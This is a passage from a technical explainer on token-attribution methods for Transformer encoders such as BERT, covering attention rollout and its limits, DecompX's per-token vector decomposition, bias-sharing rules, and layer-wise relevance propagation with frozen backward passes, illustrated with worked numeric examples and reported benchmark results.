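An error in the share assigned to the residual connection compounds across layers. Under the equal split, the path that follows the residual connection through all 12 layers has a weight of 0.5^12, or about 0.02%, compared with about 8% under the share measured in BERT.

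The residual connection also affects how much multiplying helps. With norms that leave it out, the correlation on SST-2 was 0.40 for the last layer's [CLS] row alone and 0.44 for the product over all layers. With GlobEnc's full layer score, which includes it, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.77. Leaving out the residual connection is equivalent to assuming that every position discards its old vector at every layer, which is far from what BERT does.

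Abnar and Zuidema suggest another replacement, the "effective attention" of Brunner and colleagues. A BERT head's value vectors have only 64 coordinates, so when a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally produce the same head output. Rollout would score these sets differently even though they have the same effect on the rest of the model. Effective attention removes the part of the weights that doesn't influence the head's output. However, the resulting weights can be negative, so multiplying them across layers no longer gives shares of a total. The alternative weights also don't come from the model's own queries and keys, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights in general.

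### Why the rows become alike

Each row of a rollout product is a weighted average of the rows from the layers below, and repeated averaging makes the rows more similar. Repeating the small encoder's matrix gives:

| Layers | C's row | a's row | b's row | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | (0.167, 0.667, 0.167) | (0.045, 0.409, 0.545) | 0.555 |
| 2 | (0.415, 0.421, 0.165) | (0.219, 0.563, 0.219) | (0.120, 0.510, 0.370) | 0.294 |
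| 4 | (0.284, 0.495, 0.221) | (0.240, 0.520, 0.240) | (0.206, 0.526, 0.268) | 0.078 |
| 8 | (0.245, 0.514, 0.241) | (0.242, 0.515, 0.242) | (0.240, 0.516, 0.244) | 0.005 |

After eight layers, the scores that supposedly explain C's vector would explain a's or b's equally well.

The last column is the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest sum of absolute differences between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows give weight to no token in common. The coefficient of a product of layer matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. For rollout, a layer's coefficient is at most (1 + κ)/2, where κ is the coefficient of its attention matrix. Since the softmax never gives a weight of zero, κ is below 1 and every layer brings the rows closer together.

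Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, set out this analysis and measured the effect in Transformers with 3 to 20 layers, which they trained to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The 20-layer figure corresponds to an average factor of about 0.51 per layer. The identity matrix prevents much faster shrinkage, because with 72 tokens a single layer's coefficient cannot fall below 0.493.

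The bound alone does not guarantee such a decline, because the rows could stay different if the attention matrices' own coefficients approached 1 in deeper layers. The measurements also come from rollout matrices averaged over the test set, and averaging can hide differences between rows that vary from one person to another. A single input's rows may be less alike than the averaged rows.

Similar rows can still rank tokens, because the row they share need not be uniform. But in the trained models, the shared row was only mildly uneven. At most depths, moving 7% to 8% of the total weight would have made it uniform, compared with about 1% in untrained models.

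Once the rows are nearly identical, later layers barely change the scores, because they can only average those rows, whatever their attention weights are. *GlobEnc* reports that its correlations with InputXGradient level off after a few layers, and concludes that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early. Converged rows would produce the same levelling off even if the later layers were important. Convergence may not be the whole explanation, since GlobEnc's larger residual share should slow it, but the layer 12 maps do show other positions favouring the same sentiment words as [CLS].

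Rollout rows can converge even when the hidden vectors do not, because rollout leaves out most of what a layer computes. Brunner and colleagues found that a token usually remains the largest contributor at its own position, so BERT's hidden vectors continue to differ in their sources. If rollout gives every position nearly the same row, it does not show this difference.

### Rollout in models that read from left to right

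Generative language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, while every later position passes some of its score back towards the first at each layer.

In a three-token sequence with a causal mask, if each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, the third position's attention weights are 1/3 each. After 12 layers, however, its rollout scores are 0.944 for the first token, 0.048 for the second and 0.008 for itself, a ranking due entirely to the mask.

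Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods for encoders without a mask and warned that both would be biased towards early tokens in a decoder. For decoders, they recommended first normalizing by the receptive field of attention, the positions each token can attend to.

Real models can show other distortions. Deiseroth and colleagues tried rollout on a generative model that reads an image followed by text, adding up attention only from the answer's positions. The scores concentrated on the last two image patches, which a correction for early tokens alone would not have fixed. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the mask caused this too. Removing the last patch improved the results but left that part of the image without an explanation.

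### Averaging over a dataset

In this literature, "global" can refer either to scores across all layers for one input or to scores averaged over many inputs. Biccari and colleagues use the second sense for their averaged rollout matrix. They can average entry by entry because each position in their data always holds the same measurement, such as glucose. In text, position 5 holds a different word each time, so one has to group the scores by word instead.

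Signed scores can cancel when averaged across inputs. If "funny" scores +0.4 in one review and −0.4 in another, where it follows "not", its average is 0, although it mattered in both. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4 but loses the direction, so it helps to report both averages. SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, commonly measures importance by the average absolute value. Rollout's scores cannot cancel because they are never negative.

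Rollout and SHAP estimates only partly agreed on the age-prediction models. The six measurements ranked highest by each method overlapped by 50% to 78% on average, depending on model depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Across all 72 measurements, the rank correlations were close to zero. This is limited evidence, from one dataset and three training runs per depth, that dataset-level rollout can identify a few important inputs. It does not support the rest of the ranking.

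### What one number per pair cannot carry

Multiplying layer scores would be inexact even if each layer's scores were perfect. Suppose a position p receives (1, 0) from token u and (0, 1) from token w in layer 1, with equal attention weights and, for simplicity, no residual connection. The vector at p is then (1, 1). In layer 2, [CLS] attends only to p, through a value matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero.

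| | Token u | Token w |
|---|---|---|
| Part of p's vector after layer 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Layer score, from weights, norms or ALTI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole-model score from multiplication | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Part that reaches [CLS] | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Rollout splits the credit equally, although w contributes nothing to the final vector. A more refined layer score would not help. If layer 2 kept the second coordinate instead, all the credit should go to w, but the layer scores, and so their product, would be the same.

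BERT's heads discard directions in this way. Each value matrix maps 768 coordinates to 64, so at least 704 independent directions of the input have no effect on that head's values. Other heads may keep some of these directions, so a whole layer may lose less than in the example.

Multiplying scores across layers also fails to account for cancellation between paths. If a token contributes (0, 0.3) to [CLS] along one path and (0, −0.3) along another, its total contribution is zero, but rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI can only add the two paths' weights. To avoid both errors, a method must carry each token's contribution from layer to layer as a vector and reduce it to a number only at the end.

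## Carrying token vectors through to the class score with DecompX

DecompX keeps vectors until the classifier has produced its scores. Modarressi and colleagues split the vector at every position into one part per input token and put each part through the same operations as the whole vector. With N tokens, a layer holds N × N parts instead of N vectors. In the last example, where [CLS] keeps only the first coordinate of what it receives, DecompX correctly attributes the score entirely to token u and not to token w.

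### The algorithm, component by component

At the input, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token:

```
x_{i←t}^0 = x_i^0 if i = t, and 0 otherwise
```

This vector includes BERT's position and sentence vectors, so their effects count towards the token as well.

Attention then mixes the parts. Position i collects token t's part from every position j, using the attention weights the model computed on this text:

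```
z_{i←t} = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_{j←t} W_V^h W_O^h + share of b_att
```

In layer 1, a token has a nonzero part only at its own position, so the norm-based scores measure these same parts, apart from biases. From layer 2 onwards, the sum over j collects what has reached i through other positions, and contributions pointing in opposite directions cancel. The bias b_att combines the heads' value biases with the output bias. Attention weights sum to 1, so the value biases add the same vector whatever the weights are.

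The residual connection adds the token's old part at the same position. Normalization applies the same function g as in the norm-based scores, with the whole vector's standard deviation frozen, but DecompX also shares out β:

```
u_{i←t} = z_{i←t} + x_{i←t}
y_{i←t} = g(u_{i←t}) + share of β
```

The feed-forward network is harder to split. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), which writes Transformer embeddings as sums of their components' outputs, describes this network as the only obstacle to a fully linear decomposition. That paper approximated each network by fitting a linear regression to its inputs and outputs. DecompX needs no fitting, because it freezes the activation function at the ratio of its output to its input:

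```
c_{i←t} = y_{i←t} W_1 + share of b_1
r_i = act(c_i) / c_i
f_{i←t} = (r_i × c_{i←t}) W_2 + share of b_2
```

Here c_i is the activation's input, the sum of the parts c_{i←t}. The division and the multiplication by r_i are elementwise. The second residual connection and normalization work like the first and produce the parts that enter the next layer.

After the last layer, only the parts at [CLS] matter. The pooler and classifier form another two-layer network, with tanh as the activation:

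```
p_t = x_{CLS←t}^L W_pool + share of b_pool
φ_t = (tanh(p)/p × p_t) W_cls + share of b_cls
```

The result φ_t has one coordinate per class. For each class, the tokens' scores are signed and add up to the logit. Other heads work the same way. In question answering, for example, one can carry the parts through the heads that pick the answer's first and last words.

Saturation in the pooler also affects the ratio less than it affects gradients. If a pooler coordinate has an input of 1.6, tanh returns 0.922. The ratio is 0.576 but the slope is 0.151, so an ordinary gradient would shrink everything that passes through this coordinate almost four times as much.

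### The small encoder with one layer and with two

With one layer, the parts at C are (1.2, 0, 0) from C, (0, 0.3, 0) from a and (0.4, −0.4, 0) from b. The class score is the second coordinate, so DecompX gives:

| Class score | C | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| First coordinate, for a second class | 1.2 | 0 | +0.4 | 1.6 |

ALTI and the norm-based scores rank C first for both classes, although C contributes nothing to the original class. DecompX assigns no credit to token a for its flag because it freezes the attention weights.

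A second layer shows what carrying vectors adds. Suppose, as in the rollout example, that it uses the same attention weights as the first. The nine parts after layer 1 are:

| Position | Part from C | Part from a | Part from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0) | (0.4, −0.4, 0) |
| a | (0.333, 0, 0) | (0, 0.667, 1) | (0.667, −0.667, 0) |
| b | (0.091, 0, 0) | (0, 0.409, 0) | (2.182, −2.182, 0) |

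C now attends to the three positions with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and keeps its own parts through the residual connection. Token a's contribution to the class score is

```
0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.409 + 0.3 = 0.842
```

The same sum gives −1.316 for b and 0 for C, so the class score is −0.475, apart from rounding. Rollout gave b only 0.165, the lowest score of the three, although b has the largest effect. This is because the parts of position a that come from a and b cancel in the second coordinate, so position a as a whole passes no evidence to C, but each token's evidence still passes through it.

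Scoring tokens separately for each class can also change how a highlighted word is interpreted. In one example from Modarressi and colleagues, a BERT model predicts that one sentence follows from another. GlobEnc and ALTI highlight the words "or bolted", whereas DecompX gives them little weight for this prediction and more for the opposite label, contradiction. The example does not prove that DecompX's scores for these words are correct.

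### An exact sum and a chosen split

DecompX splits each hidden vector into parts that add up to it exactly, and its token scores add up exactly to the logit. How it divides these totals among the tokens is a convention, and other divisions would also add up exactly.

BERT's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so this probability is the ratio of output to input. One alternative to the ratio is the slope, which describes how the output responds to a small change in the input.

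| Input to GELU | Output | Ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |

At an input of −1, GELU's slope is negative but the ratio of its output to its input is positive, because GELU falls slightly before it rises, with its lowest point near −0.75. Modarressi and colleagues designed the ratio rule for activations that pass through zero and never decrease. GELU does decrease for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because the outputs there are small. Passing through zero matters more in practice. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 at an input of 0.01, so its ratio would be about 50, and the parts would become very large numbers that mostly cancel.

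Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, carry token vectors through text-generating models in nearly the same way, but use the slope of the activation function's tangent line. That line generally misses the origin, so they put the leftover part of the output in a separate bias term.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a related method for large language models, divides each neuron's output among the tokens using a softmax over the tokens' parts. A token with a larger part gets a larger share, and every share has the same sign as the neuron's output.

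Suppose a neuron's input of −1 consists of +1 from one token and −2 from another:

| Rule | Token with +1 | Token with −2 | Left over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (DecompX) | +0.159 | −0.317 | 0 | −0.159 |
| Slope (Oh and Schuler) | −0.083 | +0.167 | −0.242 | −0.159 |
| Softmax (DePass) | −0.151 | −0.008 | 0 | −0.159 |

(Rounded entries can miss the total by 0.001.) Removing the first token's part would change the neuron's output from −0.159 to −0.046, so its effect is −0.113. Removing the second token's part would change the output to 0.841, so its effect is −1. The ratio therefore has the wrong sign for the first token, and the slope has the wrong sign for the second. The softmax gets both signs right but ranks the tokens in the wrong order. Under all three rules the parts add up to the total, so checking the sum can reveal a programming error but cannot show which rule divides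 the credit best.

Every rule that multiplies by a frozen number also gives no credit to a token for switching a ReLU neuron off. If one token contributes +3 to the neuron and another contributes −8, the neuron's output is 0 and both tokens get an attribution of 0.

The effect of this choice seems to depend on the alternatives. Hong and colleagues compared their softmax with a linear split like DecompX's, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on short factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Masking the top 10% of tokens reduced the correct answer's probability by 80.8% with the softmax and 59.4% with the linear split. Masking 50% reduced it by 98.2% and 92.4%. The split can therefore change the results considerably, but a softmax might not help DecompX on BERT, since this comparison used one dataset and a different architecture.

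The choice between ratio and slope may matter less. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, tested a gradient method that freezes the activation's gate, which amounts to using the ratio. Restoring the ordinary slope changed their deletion score on one image classifier only from 74.1 to 74.0. They suggest that activations often have inputs far from zero, where the ratio and slope are nearly equal. For example, at an input of 3, GELU's ratio is 0.999 and its slope is 1.012. For ReLU, the two are identical everywhere except at 0.

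A linear split has one practical advantage over the softmax. With the ratio rule, two word pieces treated as one token from the start get the sum of their separate scores, at least before biases. This does not hold for the softmax. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, "Catal" scores 6.16 and "onia" 1.27, but the whole word scores 6.38 instead of 7.43.

### Sharing out the biases

A bias does not come from any token. Leaving biases out is possible, and Modarressi and colleagues call this version NoBias, but its scores no longer add up to the logit. To restore the sum, they introduce a rule called AbsDot. If p_t is token t's part just before the model adds a bias b, then

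```
ω_t = |b · p_t| / Σ_k |b · p_k|
token t's share of b = ω_t b
```

The rule gives most of the bias to long parts that lie along the bias direction and none to parts of length zero, such as padding. Modarressi and colleagues justify the rule with this reasoning and preliminary experiments.

Adding a bias of (0, 0.7, 0) to the small encoder's attention output raises the class score from −0.1 to 0.6. The attention parts are (0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, −0.4, 0), so their dot products with the bias are 0, 0.21 and −0.28. AbsDot splits the bias in proportion to the absolute values of these products, so token a gets three sevenths and token b gets four sevenths.

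| Treatment of the bias | C | a | b | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | | −0.1 |
| Divide it equally | 0.233 | 0.533 | −0.167 | | 0.6 |
| AbsDot | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | | 0.6 |
| Keep it separate | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Token b opposes the class exactly as before, but its AbsDot score is 0. With a bias twice as large, b would score +0.4 and appear to support the class. Removing the absolute values from the rule would be worse, because the dot products would nearly cancel in the denominator, giving shares of −3 for a and 4 for b.

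Keeping the bias separate, as Oh and Schuler do, avoids these distortions. Their bias term accumulates all the model's biases through the layers, and the token scores plus this term add up to the logit. However, the term itself is not attributed to any token. Biases also absorb some of the score in the relevance methods that Arras and colleagues compare, so the token scores add up to the logit only if every bias in the model is 0. Arras and colleagues recommend using this condition to check the code.

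AbsDot scores for word pieces also can't simply be added to get the whole word's score, because the absolute value of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the absolute values.

In trained models, leaving out the biases changes the sum of the token scores much more than their ranking. Mehri and colleagues, in *LibraGrad*, ran DecompX without biases on seven image classifiers, and the sum differed from the model's output by an average of 5.5 to 911, depending on the model. In Modarressi and colleagues' masking tests on BERT, described below, leaving out the biases hardly changes the results. They still recommend including them because the scores then have a meaningful zero, so people can see which words support the class. They also report that, without biases, special tokens such as [SEP] get disproportionately large scores, which their masking tests cannot detect because they never mask special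 tokens.

### What each component contributes on BERT

Modarressi and colleagues removed one component at a time from DecompX and repeated the masking test on BERT-base. The scores are averages over texts and masking rates, and higher is better. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The last two rows are for two methods that multiply layer scores.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
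|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without the feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

Leaving out the biases slightly improved the score on three datasets and lowered it on QNLI.

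Removing the feed-forward network lowered the score much more, by 0.133 on SST-2, 0.102 on MNLI and 0.066 on HateXplain, although QNLI barely changed. Adding the same network to GlobEnc had raised its scores by at most 0.035. One likely reason for the difference is that GlobEnc reduces the network's effect in each layer to a change in vector lengths. In DecompX, the network can also turn a token's contribution towards or away from the direction the classifier uses, and later layers receive the turned vector.

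The classification head makes the largest difference on three of the four datasets, and also on QNLI when compared with the other components. Without the head, DecompX has no class score to divide, so Modarressi and colleagues score each token by the length of its part of the final [CLS] vector. This also discards the sign of the token's contribution. A word that strongly opposes the predicted class can then rank near the top, and masking it raises the probability of that class, although masking top-ranked tokens should lower it. The length also includes parts of the vector that don't affect the class score. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their contribution to the class score would separate the effect of losing the sign from that of losing the head, because it drops only the sign.

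These results complicate the case for carrying vectors between layers. Modarressi and colleagues argue that rollout loses information by reducing each part to a number in every layer, and call this the most important weakness of earlier methods. To test this, they compare DecompX without the head to GlobEnc with the feed-forward network. Both use vector lengths and omit the head, so the main remaining difference is that DecompX carries vectors between layers while GlobEnc multiplies numbers. They conclude that carrying vectors clearly helps.

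The results table in the DecompX paper supports this on MNLI, where the version without the classification head scores 0.591 against GlobEnc's 0.533, and on QNLI and HateXplain. It does not on SST-2, where the headless version scores 0.288 against GlobEnc's 0.326. The headless version also scores well below ALTI on SST-2, but ALTI measures distances instead of lengths, so the two methods differ in more than one way. Averaged over the four datasets, carrying vectors adds 0.019 to the score, while adding the head, which also gives the attributions a sign, adds 0.175.

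The example with u and w shows that the argument about lost information is still sound. But the experiments suggest that avoiding the loss helps only a little if the final step reduces each vector to its length. Carrying vectors is most valuable because it lets the method reach the classification head. A rollout score of 0.3 has no direction, so the classifier's weights cannot act on it.

ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues describe, combines the two approaches to reach the output. It first measures how much each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs raise or lower the logit, then traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens by multiplying ALTI's layer scores. This gives signed contributions without requiring a vector for every pair of positions, but it doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions back to other tokens, and it still has the errors that come from multiplying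 layer scores.

A method that better explains one model's decision may not be better at choosing the words another model needs. *FrugalPrompt* used both GlobEnc and DecompX to choose which tokens to keep when shortening prompts. GlobEnc did better in nearly all settings for classification and question answering, and usually for summarization, while DecompX did better on reasoning. The paper suggests that DecompX may keep more of the tokens that reasoning requires. These experiments measure how well a language model performs on the shortened prompt, so they provide little evidence about faithfulness.

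### Starting later in vision encoders

DecompX also applies to vision encoders with few changes. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that it produced noisy maps when it started from the first layers, and that starting later could improve the results considerably. The best starting layer was hard to choose in advance, so they added up the maps from several starting layers.

Let φ_j^(ℓ) be position j's DecompX score when the decomposition starts after layer ℓ, with each position's vector there treated as a new input token. Their two methods are

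```
PLUS:      φ_j = Σ φ_j^(ℓ) for ℓ = 0, …, L − 1
SkipPLUS:  φ_j = Σ φ_j^(ℓ) for ℓ = m, …, L − 1, where m is L/2, rounded up
```

In a 12-layer encoder, SkipPLUS adds six maps together, one starting after each of layers 6 to 11. If DecompX includes the biases, the values in each map add up to the class score, so the total is six times that score.

Starting later also changes what the scores refer to. In the two-layer version of the small encoder, SkipPLUS uses only the map that starts after layer 1:

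| Starting point | C | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (DecompX) | 0 | +0.842 | −1.316 | −0.475 |
| After layer 1 (SkipPLUS) | −0.120 | 0 | −0.355 | −0.475 |

Token a supports the class, but after layer 1 the vector at position a has a 0 in its second coordinate because it now includes evidence from b. SkipPLUS therefore scores a at 0. In general, SkipPLUS measures the contribution of the vector at each position halfway through the model. This matches the contribution of the original patch only if the vector still mostly represents that patch.

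Mehri and colleagues tested SkipPLUS on two classifiers of everyday images and one of bone X-rays. They removed patches in order of score, inserted patches in the same order, and compared the maps with people's outlines of the objects where available. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat the other methods, including DecompX on its own, except in the insertion test on one model, where it was close to the best. Agreement with outlines mainly measures plausibility, but the removal tests also provide evidence of faithfulness.

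The experiments also show the risk of multiplying layer scores. On one model, ALTI's cut-off set so many layer scores to zero that the products were almost all zero, and the maps did worse than random ones. GlobEnc had a similar problem on another model. DecompX avoids this problem because it does not multiply layer scores, so the noise in its early-layer maps must have a different cause. Mehri and colleagues do not establish the cause, and they leave tests on text encoders to future work.

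Later results confirm that DecompX's success on BERT does not always carry over to other models. In *LibraGrad*, the bias-free version of DecompX averaged 40.4 in a deletion test on six vision encoders, below the 42.6 for raw attention weights on the same models. *FocusViT* (2026) also leaves out some layers when explaining vision encoders, but it selects them adaptively instead of always skipping the first half. It also combines attention maps with class-specific gradients.

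### The cost of a vector for every pair

Storing one layer's parts for BERT-base takes N × N × 768 numbers. The table shows the memory required at four bytes per number. The values in the last column are four times larger because the vectors inside the feed-forward network have 3,072 coordinates instead of 768.

| Tokens | Ordinary hidden vectors | DecompX parts | Parts inside the feed-forward network |
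|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4 MB | 50 MB | 201 MB |
| 512 | 1.6 MB | 805 MB | 3.2 GB |

A program can discard each layer's parts once it has computed the next layer's, so these figures do not grow with the number of layers. Computation grows too, because each linear map processes N parts per position instead of one vector. *LibraGrad* lists DecompX's computation and memory, relative to an ordinary forward pass, as proportional to the number of tokens. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method on larger language models such as GPT-2 and T5.

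Tracking fewer components saves memory. Hong and colleagues' formulation allows any number of components, M, so the array has N × M × d entries, where d is the vector length. Someone who wants scores for 20 sentences in a 512-token text can track 20 components per position instead of 512, using about 4% of the memory.

This storage is needed only to see each token's contribution at every position. For the class score alone, a single backward pass through the same frozen steps gives the same token scores, apart from the biases.

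## Changing the backward pass so that gradients conserve the class score

DecompX carries a vector for every pair of positions, although the final attribution is only one number per token and class. A backward pass from the class score carries one vector per position. InputXGradient uses ordinary backpropagation for this pass, but its scores do not add up to the class score because of the softmax and layer normalization. Several methods keep the backward pass but change how it handles those two operations.

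### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. It starts with the class score as the output's "relevance" and passes this quantity back one layer at a time. Each neuron's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with outputs z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j, the rule is:

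```
R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j
```

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with output 2 and relevance 4, they receive relevance 6 and −2. An activation function has only one input, which receives all the relevance. Without biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A bias absorbs a fraction b_j / z_j of the neuron's relevance.

The division becomes unstable when z_j is close to 0, so implementations add a small number to the denominator. There is also a way to avoid dividing. Write each relevance as a neuron's value times a gradient, R_j = z_j g_j, and the rule becomes

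```
R_i = x_i Σ_j w_ij g_j
```

Backpropagation already computes this sum for a linear layer. Passing all the relevance back through an activation function requires multiplying the gradient by act(z)/z, the same ratio that DecompX freezes, instead of by the slope. LRP with these rules is therefore InputXGradient on a network with some steps frozen. Arras and colleagues prove this for each rule that the Transformer versions use.

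In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, freezing takes one call:

```
output = z * (act(z) / z).detach()
```

Detaching the factor leaves the output unchanged, but backpropagation then treats that factor as a constant. With this method, Arras and colleagues computed AttnLRP, a variant described below, 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT-base as with a toolbox that calculates every relevance explicitly.

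### Freezing attention and normalization

Ali and colleagues apply the same technique to the two Transformer components that break conservation, attention and LayerNorm. They detach the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation, then run InputXGradient as usual. Queries and keys receive no relevance because they affect the output only through the attention weights.

In the small encoder, freezing the attention weights removes every gradient entry that came through the softmax:

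| Token | Ordinary gradient | InputXGradient | Gradient with frozen weights | InputXGradient with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0.396, 1.2, 0.022) | +0.396 | (0, 1.2, 0) | 0 |
| a | (0, 0.6, 0.396) | +0.696 | (0, 0.6, 0) | +0.3 |
| b | (0, 0.2, −0.417) | −0.400 | (0, 0.2, 0) | −0.4 |
| Sum | | +0.691 | | −0.1 |

The new scores conserve the class score and equal DecompX's.

To test the rules, Ali and colleagues replaced every token with an "unknown" token, restored the originals in order of attribution score, highest first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Most of the improvement came from freezing the standard deviation used in normalization. On SST-2, plain InputXGradient scored 0.847, compared with 0.855 when only the attention weights were frozen, 0.907 when only the standard deviation was frozen, and 0.908 when both were. Freezing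 both did best on all nine datasets, though freezing attention alone lowered the score on IMDb from 0.920 to 0.911.

They also used the method to look for bias in a sentiment classifier by attributing the difference between the positive and negative scores to names in film reviews. Female and male names had similar distributions of scores. Common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" were among those that pushed hardest towards "positive", while "Chan" and "Castro" were among those that pushed hardest towards "negative".

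According to Arras and colleagues, these early implementations kept the activation function's ordinary slope. Matching DecompX exactly requires freezing the activation ratios too.

### Why pushing forward and pulling backward agree

If the attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios (including the ratio for the pooler's tanh) are all constants, every remaining step either multiplies by a fixed matrix or adds a fixed vector. The network is then linear on this input, apart from the biases.

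Put all the tokens' input vectors end to end in one long row X. Let B_ℓ be the matrix that layer ℓ applies to the row, including its residual connections, and let h_c be the column that turns the final row into the score for class c. Then

```
s_c = X B_1 B_2 … B_L h_c + bias terms
```

Now let X_t be the same row with zeros everywhere except at token t. These rows add up to X, so token t's share is X_t B_1 B_2 … B_L h_c. There are two ways to compute it:

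```
forward:    φ_t = ((X_t B_1) B_2 … B_L) h_c
backward:   φ_t = X_t (B_1 (B_2 … (B_L h_c)))
```

Matrix multiplication is associative, so the forward and backward orders give the same result. The forward order is DecompX without biases, and it needs a separate product for each token. In the backward order, the product of everything to the right of X_t is the gradient of the class score in the frozen network. This gradient is the same for all tokens, and multiplying it by X_t gives InputXGradient.

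We can check this on the two-layer version of the small encoder. Only the second coordinates matter here, because the class score is a second coordinate and the values keep the coordinates separate.

| | C | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient after layer 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gradient at the input | 1.658 | 1.684 | 0.658 |
| Input's second coordinate | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
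| Score | 0 | +0.842 | −1.316 |

For example, token a's entry at the input is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.333 + 0.2 × 0.818 = 1.684, with one term for each position the token reaches in layer 1. The scores equal those DecompX obtained by tracking nine vectors.

Mehri and colleagues incidentally tested this result in *LibraGrad* when they ran both bias-free DecompX and InputXGradient with frozen steps on seven image classifiers. On six of them, the deletion scores differed by at most 1.6 points (51.1 and 51.1 on one, 38.9 and 40.5 on another). Small gaps are not surprising, because exact equality would require the two programs to agree in every detail. On the seventh, EVA2-S, the scores were 46.8 and 64.1, probably because DecompX's formulas do not cover that model's gated feed-forward layers.

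The equivalence does not extend to AbsDot, DecompX's rule for dividing biases among tokens. AbsDot needs the absolute value of each token's dot product with the bias, and a backward pass never computes the separate token parts. A backward pass can instead give each bias its own score, the bias times its gradient. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also writes LRP as a product of matrices, and calls a rule conserving if every column of its matrix sums to 1.

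### The cost of each direction

Unlike DecompX, a backward pass through frozen steps takes about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation, however long the text is. One layer's gradient takes as much memory as that layer's hidden vectors. For a 512-token text, this is 1/512 of the memory that DecompX's parts need. A program can also recompute some activations instead of storing them all, so that the memory for stored activations grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers.

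But each backward pass attributes only one number to the tokens. Attributing three class scores takes three passes, although the difference between two scores takes only one. DecompX attributes all the class scores at once and also gives each token's part of every hidden vector. Getting the tokens' parts of the final [CLS] vector by going backward would take 768 passes, one per coordinate. The backward direction is therefore better for explaining a decision, and the forward direction for studying the hidden vectors.

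### Pruning and scaling gradient paths

*LibraGrad* derives the frozen steps from how InputXGradient handles products and quotients. If two functions each conserve their output under InputXGradient, counting the biases' scores, the scores for their product add up to twice its output. This happens because the gradient runs through both factors, and each route recovers the whole output. For a quotient, the two routes cancel and the total is 0. The product case causes the double count in attention, and the quotient case causes the vanishing scores in layer normalization.

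LibraGrad, by Mehri and colleagues, changes the backward pass in two ways. Pruning treats one factor of a product as a constant, so that only the other factor receives credit. Scaling keeps the gradients to both factors but multiplies them by numbers that add up to 1. LibraGrad prunes the attention weights, the standard deviation and the gate inside activations such as GELU. It uses scaling only where a feed-forward layer multiplies two branches.

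On the seven image classifiers, this raised InputXGradient's average deletion score from 30.7 to 45.1, while Integrated Gradients scored 32.1. It also raised the score from 40.6 to 64.2 for FullGrad+, which sums InputXGradient maps from every layer, plus bias scores. For the simpler FullGrad, which does not sum the layers' maps, the repairs reduced the average error in matching the models' outputs from 11.0 to 0.0.

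Like SkipPLUS, FullGrad+ includes maps that score later layers' vectors, not the original image patches.

Removing the repairs one at a time from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S shows which steps matter:

| Backward pass | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 |
| Ordinary activation slope | 71.6 |
| No bias scores | 71.5 |
| No scaling in the gated feed-forward layer | 67.0 |
| Attention weights not frozen | 65.2 |
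| Standard deviation not frozen | 49.9 |
| Neither attention weights nor standard deviation frozen | 61.2 |
| No repairs | 48.0 |

Normalization again matters most, as in Ali and colleagues' experiments on text. Omitting two repairs gives better results than omitting only the normalization repair, so errors can partly offset each other, and adding one correct rule may make an attribution worse.

LibraGrad did not improve every score. With another model, on bone X-rays, it lowered InputXGradient's score from 25.5 to 21.6. All these results come from vision models.

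### AttnLRP and credit for attracting attention

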